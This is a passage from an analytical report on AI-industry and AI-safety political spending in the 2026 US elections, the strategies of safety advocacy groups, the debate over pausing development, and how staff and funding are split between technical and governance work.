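| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Money raised, by its own account | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |

The two networks disagree less about policy than their advertising suggests. Both told CNBC they wanted some regulation, and CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that they overlapped on protecting children. Leading the Future even supports the RAISE Act in its final, weaker form. Carson accepts that federal law may override state law if it deals with the problems properly. The main dispute is therefore about preemption, specifically how much regulation Congress must pass before federal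 law overrides state law.

The rivalry is also commercial. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for customers, staff and capital. But OpenAI itself did not fund Leading the Future, and many of its employees disliked how Brockman was spending his money.

Meta worked mainly at the state level. It funded super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California, and it and Google backed another that focuses on races for California's legislature, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. This choice makes sense for a company that would have had to obey SB 1047. A few dozen state legislators had been writing laws on frontier AI, and Congress had passed none by 2026.

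### The Bores primary

Most of what people believe about AI money in elections comes from one contest. In October 2025 Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress. Leading the Future made Bores its chief target. In an early advertisement, the network's allies said laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

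Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, which implies that Public First spent about $13 million to help him. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts spending in support of Bores at about $15 million. That figure may include the nearly $2 million that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, spent on Bores through a separate super PAC, which would roughly account for the difference.

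On either count, AI money favoured Bores by more than three to two, but he lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026. Leading the Future did not gain a friendlier member of Congress, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. He has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Calvin argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". He also noticed that the network did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Bores thought the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI".

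The attacks probably made Bores famous. Few state legislators get national news coverage, and voters who dislike technology billionaires had a reason to consider a candidate those billionaires opposed. But neither his rise in the polls nor the vote count shows how much the backlash helped him. Public First was spending more on praising him than Leading the Future was on criticizing him, and any serious candidate becomes better known during a campaign. The attacks may also have raised Bores to second place and then kept him from reaching first, by giving undecided voters a reason to prefer someone with similar views and less controversy.

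Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology money in politics, told NPR before the vote that one junior member of Congress would matter little to AI regulation. She thought the networks mainly wanted to send a message to other politicians. If so, the message was mixed, because a legislator considering sponsoring a frontier AI bill could see that it might bring $8 million of attacks but also $13 million of help. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose transparency bill the White House had called "unfixable", made AI super PACs an issue in his campaign and won his race for the state Senate.

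The help is still less certain than the attacks. Public First could afford to spend $13 million defending one prominent ally, but not every state legislator who angered the industry. A politician with less support might reasonably have decided to avoid the subject.

### The midterm results

Leading the Future was losing support well before November. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman withdrew a $25 million gift after OpenAI staff protested, and a spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted giving at all. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report this with some satisfaction, partly because their newsletter's own coverage had helped stir up the protests. They think the network alienated donors with partisan moves and misjudged how the public would react to that summer's incidents with AI systems. In October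 even OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The network also grew cautious about where it spent. By late October, according to Sledge, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Some of Leading the Future's spending now had little to do with its purpose, including $200,000 to support a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

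Leading the Future spent heavily on only one competitive race in November. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

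The network's record in the primaries looks much better. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. That record is weak evidence of the network's power, because it often backed candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how much a super PAC can raise its success rate by its choice of races. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

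By July, Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only the Bores race. In October it gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53. Among the smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, and Tomorrow Together, a new safety group, announced $4 million of spending.

After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Hashim (2026) agreed in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the safety groups had "won big". That description is too generous if it covers both parties. Stan cites a tally of the closest races in which most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, including some backed by Public First. Democrats generally did well regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

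### What the totals count

Reports of AI spending in the 2026 elections differ by a factor of five, mostly because they count different things:

| Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| About $44 million | Spending by the two networks on 40 candidates for Congress, to the end of June |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two networks in the primaries |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle |
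| Over $200 million | Money the two networks said they had raised by the end of June, spent or not |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

White attributes about $170 million of the largest figure to cryptocurrency. That leaves roughly $80 million for AI, which matches the $79 million that Stan takes from White's tracker. This is the best single number for spending on Congress, but it excludes Meta's spending on state races and the companies' ordinary lobbying.

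Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million, but it spent about $34 million on candidates for Congress and had about $20 million left. Some of the $125 million may have been pledges, since Brockman withdrew one of his, and NPR, citing federal filings, reported a total of just over $75 million in June. The network also paid staff and supported at least one candidate for governor. Candidates faced much less money than the headlines of 2025 had led them to expect.

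### Why the landslide hides the effect of the money

The Democrats won by so much in November 2026 that nobody can say with confidence what AI money changed. The morning after the vote, Hashim expected them to finish with perhaps 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House, by some measures their best result since Watergate. They won in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina.

In a hypothetical example, a Republican would win by 2 points in an ordinary year, but the national mood lowers the party's margin by 6 points and an AI super PAC's advertisements raise it by 1. The candidate would lose by 3 points instead of 4, and newspapers would report that the super PAC lost even though its advertisements helped. A safety group that backed a Democrat in the same state would be reported to have won, even though its candidate would have won without it.

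Comparing races that attracted money with races that didn't would not solve the problem, because the networks chose their races deliberately. They funded safe seats to gain grateful allies, and close races because they were close. A primary is a somewhat better test, since all the candidates belong to the same party and the national swing between parties doesn't affect the result. But in the one primary where AI groups spent heavily, there were large sums on both sides.

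Other industries and donors fared just as badly. Cryptocurrency companies spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, from returning to the Senate, but he won. The result is better evidence that money could not save Republicans that year than that money cannot buy elections, which The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026) says it proves. Leading the Future's $4.8 million in South Carolina might well have failed even if voters there had no opinion about AI.

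Few voters chose a candidate because of AI. In a New York Times and Siena poll, less than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as their most important issue, against 22 per cent for the economy. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) accepts these numbers but argues that AI still had some effect, because it contributed to worries about jobs, electricity bills and corruption. The campaigns seem to have thought so too. The Democratic campaign committee's suggested messages mentioned AI or data centres in almost half of the key House races, and one advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

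Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These results are a stronger sign of public opinion than any candidate's victory, but they concern land, water and electricity more than dangerous models, so they do not show that voters support AI safety laws such as SB 1047.

The money may have mattered most by leading members of Congress to quietly drop bills, an effect that election results don't show. White argues that such super PACs have power because members fear them. That fear has probably faded since Leading the Future lost its most expensive competitive race and some of its best donors. Hashim expects a frontier law stronger than the FRONTIER Act, perhaps with compulsory testing, to be easier to pass in early 2027. Leading the Future still has its $20 million, and Hashim expects its remaining donors to return in 2028 with a more partisan plan.

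## How policy-focused safety organisations changed their strategy

Before 2025 most safety organisations tried to change policy by explaining AI to officials. In February 2025, shortly after the Paris summit, Leicht argued that this approach had stopped working because politicians had formed their own views of AI, and many thought they knew more than they did. Politicians could also find out in seconds which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, so experts who had supported the bill could no longer pass as neutral.

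Advocates therefore had to give politicians some other reason to listen, and Leicht thought they had none. Voters told pollsters they favoured safety rules but did not rank AI among their most important issues. Neither party had adopted the cause. Safety was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but Democrats had hardly protested when Trump reversed Biden's policies, so advocates could not count on a Democratic victory to revive it. Congress quietly passes some bipartisan measures, but only when neither party has to give up much. Safety rules clashed with the Republicans' promise to deregulate and looked risky to anyone worried about a race with China.

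Some people who lobbied legislators came away thinking that officials knew little about the most serious risks from AI. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, found it "humbling and startling" how many staff had never heard that AI could endanger the public on a catastrophic scale. Alfour, who devised the lobbying plan of the British group ControlAI, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most policymakers had not heard of extinction risk, and that think tanks worried too much about respectability to tell them. Another essay from 2026, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover".

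All three sources wanted the field to do more advocacy, which gave them a reason to stress officials' ignorance. But their evidence is compatible with Leicht's argument, because a senator can have firm opinions about AI and jobs without having heard why a model might deceive its developer. Advocates were too late to introduce politicians to AI, but they could often still be the first to explain this danger to them.

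Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was more hopeful than Leicht. *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggested that advocates do three things at once. They could try to raise political interest by persuading officials directly or through the public. They could propose policies that reduce AI risk while also serving goals that governments already have, such as using AI to speed up vaccine development, improving the state's ability to track new capabilities, or preparing for an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure. Whittlestone insisted that the benefit to those existing goals be genuine. Finally, they could draft laws that had no chance of passing yet and keep them ready for when an incident or a startling new model revived political interest.

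Leicht had warned against relying on such a moment, because AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". But a warning did come before any catastrophe, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The next month, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream* reported that AI safety had quickly become more visible in Washington and that American and Chinese leaders had discussed it in Beijing.

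### Five adaptations

Safety organisations adapted in five main ways, and some tried more than one:

| Adaptation | Examples | What it was meant to provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recasting aims as national security | CAIP | Demands that Republicans could accept |
| Moving to states and other countries | Encode, ControlAI | Legislators willing to act |
| Building public campaigns | PauseAI, MIRI | Voters who cared about AI risk |
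| Entering elections | CAIP, Tomorrow Together | Politicians with something to gain or lose |
| Turning to technical governance | FAR.AI | Ways to check what developers say |

The annual US defence bill gave organisations a practical reason to talk about security. Congress almost always passes it, so a safety measure attached to it doesn't need its own majority. In 2025 several congressional offices invited CAIP to suggest additions to the defence bill or to general spending bills, and it submitted 15. CAIP could do this without changing its view of which dangers mattered.

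The Trump administration later took up some of the same dangers. At its first meeting, in October 2026, the president's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", according to Hashim and Irwin. It also told an official to set up a way of reporting incidents. The administration disliked the word "safety" but was willing to study the loss of control over models as a security problem. The behaviour of new models is a more likely reason for this than advocates' changes in wording.

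Encode and ControlAI looked for legislators outside Congress. Encode moved from SB 1047 to the less demanding SB 53. ControlAI went to British politicians with the most alarming version of the argument, that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Alfour says many policy experts had advised against that approach. Some members of the House of Lords have since called for emergency powers, but ministers still oppose a law on frontier AI.

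The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, made a more striking change. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, MIRI's leaders had for decades treated persuading the public as a distraction. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They met Senator Bernie Sanders the following February, and in March Soares spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco.

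PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems, had been holding protests for longer. Its organisers welcome anyone who accepts the group's proposals, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. Other activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies in 2025. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London because he thought a one-day PauseAI protest had been too easy to ignore.

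In elections, safety organisations went from endorsing candidates to paying for advertisements. As a 501(c)(4) organisation, CAIP could back particular bills and candidates, but its donors could not deduct their gifts. It endorsed two candidates for Congress who had promised to promote AI safety. One of them, Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, later sent AI chief executives a letter that echoed some of the language in CAIP's candidate survey.

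Spending was much higher two years later. By 6 November 2026, super PACs that favoured AI safety or opposed the power of technology companies had spent $44.4 million on the midterms, compared with $27.9 million by the industry's side (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). Tomorrow Together, which supports regulating both AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*), though this result is hard to interpret because it came in a landslide year.

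Technical governance means building the tools that rules depend on, such as a way for outsiders to verify a developer's claim that a model is safe. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit known for finding weaknesses in AI systems, announced a new division for this work in January 2026, after donors promised it more than $30 million. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans to work with safety institutes, think tanks and policymakers in Britain, the United States and the European Union. SB 53 lets developers write their own safety plans, so regulators who enforce it could use such tools. A government uninterested in new rules might also want the tools to assess the AI systems it buys.

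FAR.AI is a technical organisation that moved towards policy. A policy organisation that had started hiring engineers could have the same kind of division, and a donor could not tell from the name alone which change had happened.

### The Center for AI Policy

Before it ran out of money, CAIP had been doing almost exactly what Whittlestone advises, which is to prepare laws in advance. Four volunteers with no political experience launched the group in June 2023. In April 2024 it published a model law under which private auditors would examine the most advanced systems and a small government office would check the auditors' work. The office could block a release if an audit was inadequate. Wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter, and groups that had suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue.

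The government would also have had emergency powers. Green-Lowe wanted it to be able to order a pause, though he was not calling for one. He targeted Congress because its laws last longer than a president's orders and can override state laws.

In 2025 Green-Lowe appealed for donations, warning that the Center for AI Policy would otherwise close within 30 days. It did close, and in its last normal week the staff were still finishing an estimate of what the model law would cost, according to its *AI Policy Weekly #77*.

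CAIP's achievements are hard to judge. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills, but none of those bills passed, and Green-Lowe said he couldn't name the offices because of Washington etiquette. CAIP was also the only organisation that publicly endorsed the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which offered $5 million to develop checks on people who order synthetic DNA. The lack of other endorsements is a sign of neglect, since AI-assisted biological weapons were one of the field's main worries and the bill was cheap and uncontroversial.

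A former employee's account of the closure, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, sets out the case against the funders. Green-Lowe had estimated that AI governance employed three researchers for every advocate, and the employee thought the ratio was closer to five to one. Less than 3 per cent of the field's money went to advocacy. More than ten fellowships trained researchers, while none trained people to go directly into advocacy. The major funders themselves employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and they liked projects with quick, visible results. Green-Lowe argued that ideas don't reach Congress by themselves, and estimated that an average congressional staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

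Funders had reasons to be cautious about funding advocacy. A clumsy lobbyist can turn a party against AI safety or help pass a bad law, while a weak research paper just wastes money. Some also worried that a second-rate group would use up officials' limited time. The former employee thought this worry was exaggerated, because a politician who finds one event interesting may well accept the next invitation. The ratio of researchers to advocates doesn't show whether the balance was right, since a hundred lobbyists can use the same draft law.

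The same account also weakens the case against the funders. Its writer had begun by blaming them, but people familiar with the funding pointed instead to CAIP's own mistakes. It had hired too fast, given people jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members left early after disagreements about its direction. At least one large donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had supported both CAIP and other advocates. The evidence suggests that funders held advocacy to a high standard and that CAIP didn't meet it, for partly avoidable reasons.

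CAIP's closure was still a loss. Its former employee knew of no other advocacy organisation developing a similarly ambitious law. A year later, after Mythos, members of Congress wanted such laws. The FRONTIER Act's independent checks and emergency orders resemble what CAIP had proposed in 2024. This may be a coincidence, but by then an organisation that had spent three years refining the details would have been useful.

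### New labels and new agendas

Leicht expected many organisations to respond to Trump's victory by talking about "AI security" instead of "AI safety", and he thought this would fool nobody. Officials would notice that the new head of AI security was the old head of AI safety, making the same requests. A new name could work only if it reflected a change that had already happened. He asked which of their 2023 demands advocates were willing to give up, and heard little discussion of it. Some had added stricter export controls and better-protected data centres to their demands without dropping any.

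Green-Lowe described the April 2025 version of CAIP's model law as "more Republican-friendly". It relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. This was a substantive change because it reduced the role of the state, which many Republicans object to. But the revised law still let the government block a release, which was the power the administration was least likely to accept.

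Britain's institute changed its name but mostly kept its agenda. A government department can do this because it doesn't have to persuade hostile officials to meet it. An advocacy group that really agreed with a security agenda would probably have had to give up something important, such as its support for limits on open models or its opposition to a race with China. Safety advocates had long feared that treating AI as a weapon would speed up that race.

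### The argument over a mass movement

By the autumn of 2025, some advocates had concluded that if politicians responded to voters, the field should organise voters. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht (2025) disagreed, mainly because useful rules for AI change with the technology faster than a mass movement can revise its demands. A rule based on training computation, for example, may be obsolete within two years. A movement also has no visible measure of whether the risk from AI has fallen, whereas people who campaign for safer roads can count deaths.

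Leicht also expected that few people would march about deceptive models, so organisers would have to recruit people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and those people would soon set the direction. He thought opponents would trace the money and dismiss even sincere public concern as paid for by donors, and that extremists would embarrass the experts. He preferred narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, which had paired its youth campaigning with laws against child sexual abuse material.

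Advocates of a movement answered that the public was already angry and that somebody would organise that anger. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political group, told Transformer that people could worry about jobs and surveillance and still believe in Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Leicht can reasonably cite this as evidence that a broad movement would neglect extinction, and McCoy can reasonably use it to argue that extinction will reach Congress only alongside more popular causes.

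In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thought that colleagues had an exaggerated fear of the public, as if it were "a wild and crazy god one could awaken". Grace also thought that over-regulating AI would do far less harm than under-regulating it, so a movement with clumsy demands would still be worth having. That conclusion depends on a high estimate of the danger, and Leicht worried, in part, that clumsy demands would not reduce the danger at all.

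Evidence from other movements is mixed. Research by Social Change Lab, described in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, suggests that unpopular protesters can still help their cause. Insulate Britain annoyed the public by blocking major roads, but its protests made home insulation a prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht accepted that this can happen if people see the moderates as clearly separate from the radicals, but he doubted that they would if the same donors funded both. The leader of PauseAI's British branch found hope in the campaign against the slave trade, but that campaign took 20 years to end the trade, and abolishing slavery in Britain's colonies took roughly another 30, much longer than most people in the safety field expect to have.

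### How Leicht's warnings held up

In February 2025, Leicht advised the field against three tempting kinds of success: getting the most out of existing agreements, supporting state laws, and allying with groups that opposed AI for other reasons. He thought each would bring little benefit and give opponents something to use against safety advocates later.

Leicht's warning about state laws was partly right. After SB 53 passed, a White House adviser accused the safety field of using one state to regulate the whole country, much as Leicht had predicted. But House Republicans had tried to block state AI laws four months before Newsom signed the bill, so staying out of California legislation would not have won the field much goodwill. Leicht also imagined headlines about startups driven away by a careless law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act gave opponents few such stories, because the laws' main duties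 apply only to the largest developers.

Leicht also overlooked that state laws could be useful leverage in negotiating a federal one. He had better reason to doubt that a state could change what the leading developers build. Nobody has shown that SB 53 has stopped or delayed a dangerous model.

His warning about alliances against data centres looks wrong as a political forecast. He feared that such alliances would give safety advocates a reputation for slowing progress, but the local ballot measures of November 2026 showed that voters supported slowing data-centre construction. Newton (2026) reports in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that Gina Hinojosa unseated the Republican governor of Texas after calling for an immediate halt to new data centres. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the data-centre capacity that companies planned to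 add in the United States.

It is unclear whether these victories make AI safer. A shortage of computing power could slow every developer down, which many in the safety field would welcome. But a county's ban on building data centres doesn't require companies to test their models, and they can build elsewhere. Some populists thought it was a mistake to tie AI regulation to the fight over data centres, even though the populists had made the bans their main source of leverage, according to an earlier edition of Gage's guide (*The AI Factions*). Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, said that safety advocates and data-centre protesters can't even agree on the facts about water use.

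The predictions about a mass movement are harder to test, because no mass movement had formed by the spring of 2026. Soares spoke at the March protest in San Francisco, which drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The biggest jump in public attention that year came after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 9 September and wrote on X that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how interest surged after that post and grew further when chief executives called for a slowdown.

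Leicht's fear of extremists was justified. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 over a reported threat from an activist. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which unreservedly condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to reach the general public, but dropped him about two weeks later when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

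These incidents did less political damage than Leicht expected. Seven months after the attack on Altman's house, candidates who favoured regulating AI did well, and 56 per cent of voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. Larger shares named other issues, such as the cost of living, so AI was still not most people's top priority. But voters now counted it among their concerns, which they had not done when Leicht wrote in early 2025.

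His prediction that opponents would dismiss public concern as the work of donors also came true, and probably would have even without a movement. Reporters had been tracing the field's funding since 2023, when the field was deliberately avoiding the public. His warning that other causes would take over held up best. Voters in 2026 mostly heard about electricity bills, jobs and the power of rich men, and the politicians they elected owe little to people who worry about deceptive models.

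### Stopping developers or backing the most careful ones

Once political power seemed within reach, safety advocates began to argue about what to do with the AI companies. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, started the main dispute on 31 October 2026. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) compares two plans. Plan A is a global pause in AI development, preferably lasting decades. Plan C applies if Plan A fails. The companies that take alignment seriously would build as large a lead as they could, stop just short of superintelligence, and use that lead to do alignment research with help from their very capable models. They would release the result only when a careless rival was about to overtake them.

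Alexander supports working for Plan A. He argues against a position he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), which holds that a careful company should stop even if nobody follows, and that its employees should quit even if they work on alignment. Alexander thinks this would ruin the backup plan while adding little or nothing to the chance of a global pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied within days in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He grants Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may well fail and much of the remaining hope depends on what happens if it does. But he thinks most actions help both plans. Coxon's resignation is a good test of this claim. Anthropic lost one worried employee, and the resignation drew more attention to the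 risk than any protest had, which helped Plan A and slightly hurt Plan C. If hundreds of alignment researchers left the most careful company, the loss to Plan C would be much larger, and the later resignations would draw less attention.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version of the unilateral pause that Alexander mostly left aside. A company would stop research on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if its rivals did not stop too. A company that was six months ahead and paused for two would gain time for everyone if its rivals followed, and would resume with a four-month lead if they didn't. Under Plan C, it would have kept all six months for the end, when its models could help most with alignment. The choice therefore depends on whether two months are worth more as an invitation to rivals now or as research time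 later, and nobody can calculate that with confidence.

Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and UK AISI, also explains why "we will stop if the others do" is harder to arrange than it sounds. Someone in the company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the others have stopped, and companies rarely base large decisions on such evidence. It may be simpler to stop first and watch what happens.

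Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compared it to the openly nationalist argument for racing ahead, since both justify good people building something dangerous before bad people do. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Alexander would prefer nobody raced. But it shows the main weakness of Plan C as advice, which is that every developer believes it is the careful one, and OpenAI's founders once described their company in much the same way.

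The dispute affects whom policy organisations treat as an ally. An organisation that accepts Plan C has a reason to protect Anthropic's lead, and perhaps to oppose a law that would slow Anthropic more than its rivals. That would be close to what David Sacks accuses the field of doing. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), by an adviser to the safety group Guardrails Alliance, takes the opposite position. It argues that any rule strong enough to matter will reduce profits, so the field should expect no frontier developer to back such a rule when its support would matter. Anthropic's record on earlier bills is more mixed than that. But the company also pays for safety advocacy through Public First, and an organisation that takes such money will find it harder to persuade anyone that it would support a law Anthropic opposed.

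## Whether staff and funding moved back to technical work

Political defeat explains little of the new money for technical AI safety research. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, doubled its spending on technical safety and related work in 2025 and expected to almost triple it in 2026. Its spending on governance probably grew too, although by late 2026 it looked as though many researchers and donors had given up on politics and returned to technical work.

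### What would count as moving back

People who talk about a move back to technical work may mean any of three changes, and each needs its own evidence:

| Change | Evidence it needs | Evidence that exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People or money leave governance for technical work | Career histories, and each donor's grants by type of work and year | A few individual cases and incomplete grant records |
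| Technical work grows faster than governance work | Counts made by the same method before and after the reversal | A headcount from September 2025 and some funders' totals |
| Governance work gets a technical label | Descriptions of the same jobs and projects over several years | A few examples |

The ratio of technical to governance staff can change without anyone switching. If a field has 600 technical and 500 governance staff, and 400 newcomers join technical organisations, the technical share rises from 55 to 67 per cent. The share would rise further if a think tank of 20 people began calling itself a technical governance laboratory without changing its work.

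### The headcount of September 2025

The most detailed recent count of the field, from September 2025, is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work (two half-time researchers count as one) and about 500 in non-technical work. The person who made the count had estimated 300 and 100, respectively, in 2022. The non-technical category is somewhat wider than governance because it includes forecasting and some general research as well as policy and advocacy.

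The compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated from their websites how many people at each worked on AI safety. The estimates totalled 620 technical and 489 non-technical staff. For institutes that also work on other subjects, the compiler had to guess what fraction of the staff to include.

The non-technical list includes three government offices: the European AI Office with 50 people, the policy side of UK AISI with 25, and CAISI with 10. None of them existed in 2022. Part of the field's apparent turn to policy was therefore governments hiring officials. The technical list also includes 51 people on the British government's payroll, 50 of them at UK AISI, so a fair comparison removes both groups:

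| | Technical | Non-technical | Technical staff per non-technical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 3.0 |
| September 2025, as published | 620 | 489 | 1.3 |
| Without the government offices on the non-technical list | 620 | 404 | 1.5 |
| Without government staff on either list | 569 | 404 | 1.4 |

Non-technical staff grew about fivefold in three years, or about fourfold if government staff are excluded. Technical staff almost doubled, so the balance moved sharply towards governance by either measure.

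Readers objected to parts of the count. An academic who works on technical safety pointed out that it measures employment at organisations known for AI safety, and that many researchers elsewhere do the same work without using the name. The academic also thought Chinese research institutes were missing. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where the count listed 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI. The count also included policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not at Anthropic. The compiler accepted most of these objections and promised corrections.

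The lists contain other errors. Apart Research, a technical group, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, about twice the number counted. The lists also omit RAND, the Horizon Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which all employ people to work on AI policy.

These mistakes partly cancel out, and they would have to be very large to reverse the trend. With 404 non-technical staff, the field would have needed about 1,200 technical staff to keep the 2022 ratio. The ratio could have stayed the same only if the 2025 count missed half of the technical researchers and the 2022 count missed hardly any.

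The count is very weak evidence of how the field responded to the political reversal, because it appeared only ten months after Trump's election and seven months after the Paris summit. Someone who lost faith in policy that winter might have needed a year to retrain and find a research job, and an organisation's website might have taken longer to reflect the change. An organisation with a two-year grant would probably have finished the promised work first.

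### Hiring and training since then

Nobody appears to have repeated the count in 2026. Vacancies would be a good early indicator, because employers advertise new kinds of jobs before their staff lists change, but no job board seems to have published a yearly split between technical and governance posts. Technical staff had already been growing by about 21 per cent a year, so a total of 750 in September 2026 would mean only that growth had continued at the same rate.

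Training programmes have expanded. MATS, which pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, was training a little over 100 people a year in early 2025. A year later it was running several intakes a year of about 100 each, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It admitted only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, so it could have grown further without running out of candidates. MATS says more than 80 per cent of its former fellows now work full-time on AI safety or security.

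BlueDot Impact, which began by teaching online courses on AI, now pays people to enter the field. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, all but 27 of them that year, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from Manifund, a platform that funds safety projects. One BlueDot programme offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. The totals don't separate programmers who become alignment researchers from lawyers who start drafting AI bills, but they suggest that much of the field's growth comes from people who previously worked outside it.

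Technical organisations are also hiring. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers during 2026. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity.

In most known cases, people who changed their kind of work moved away from technical work. MIRI is on the technical list with 10 staff until 2024, and on the non-technical list with 5 from that year. It had worked on the mathematics of alignment for about a decade before turning to policy and public communication, and it kept campaigning after governments lost interest.

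Geoffrey Irving left UK AISI and now leads Resolution, a new alignment organisation. This was not a move back to technical work, because he was already a technical researcher when he worked for the government. *Regranting in 2026* records that Resolution also absorbed Timaeus, a small interpretability group founded in 2023, so some of its first staff came from technical work too. There is no public record of how many Center for AI Policy employees went into research after the organisation closed.

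### Coefficient Giving's expansion

The evidence that technical work grew faster is much stronger for money. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gave totals for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". The funder's earlier reports separate out technical safety research:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
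| Technical safety research alone | $46 million | $157 million | No separate figure |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
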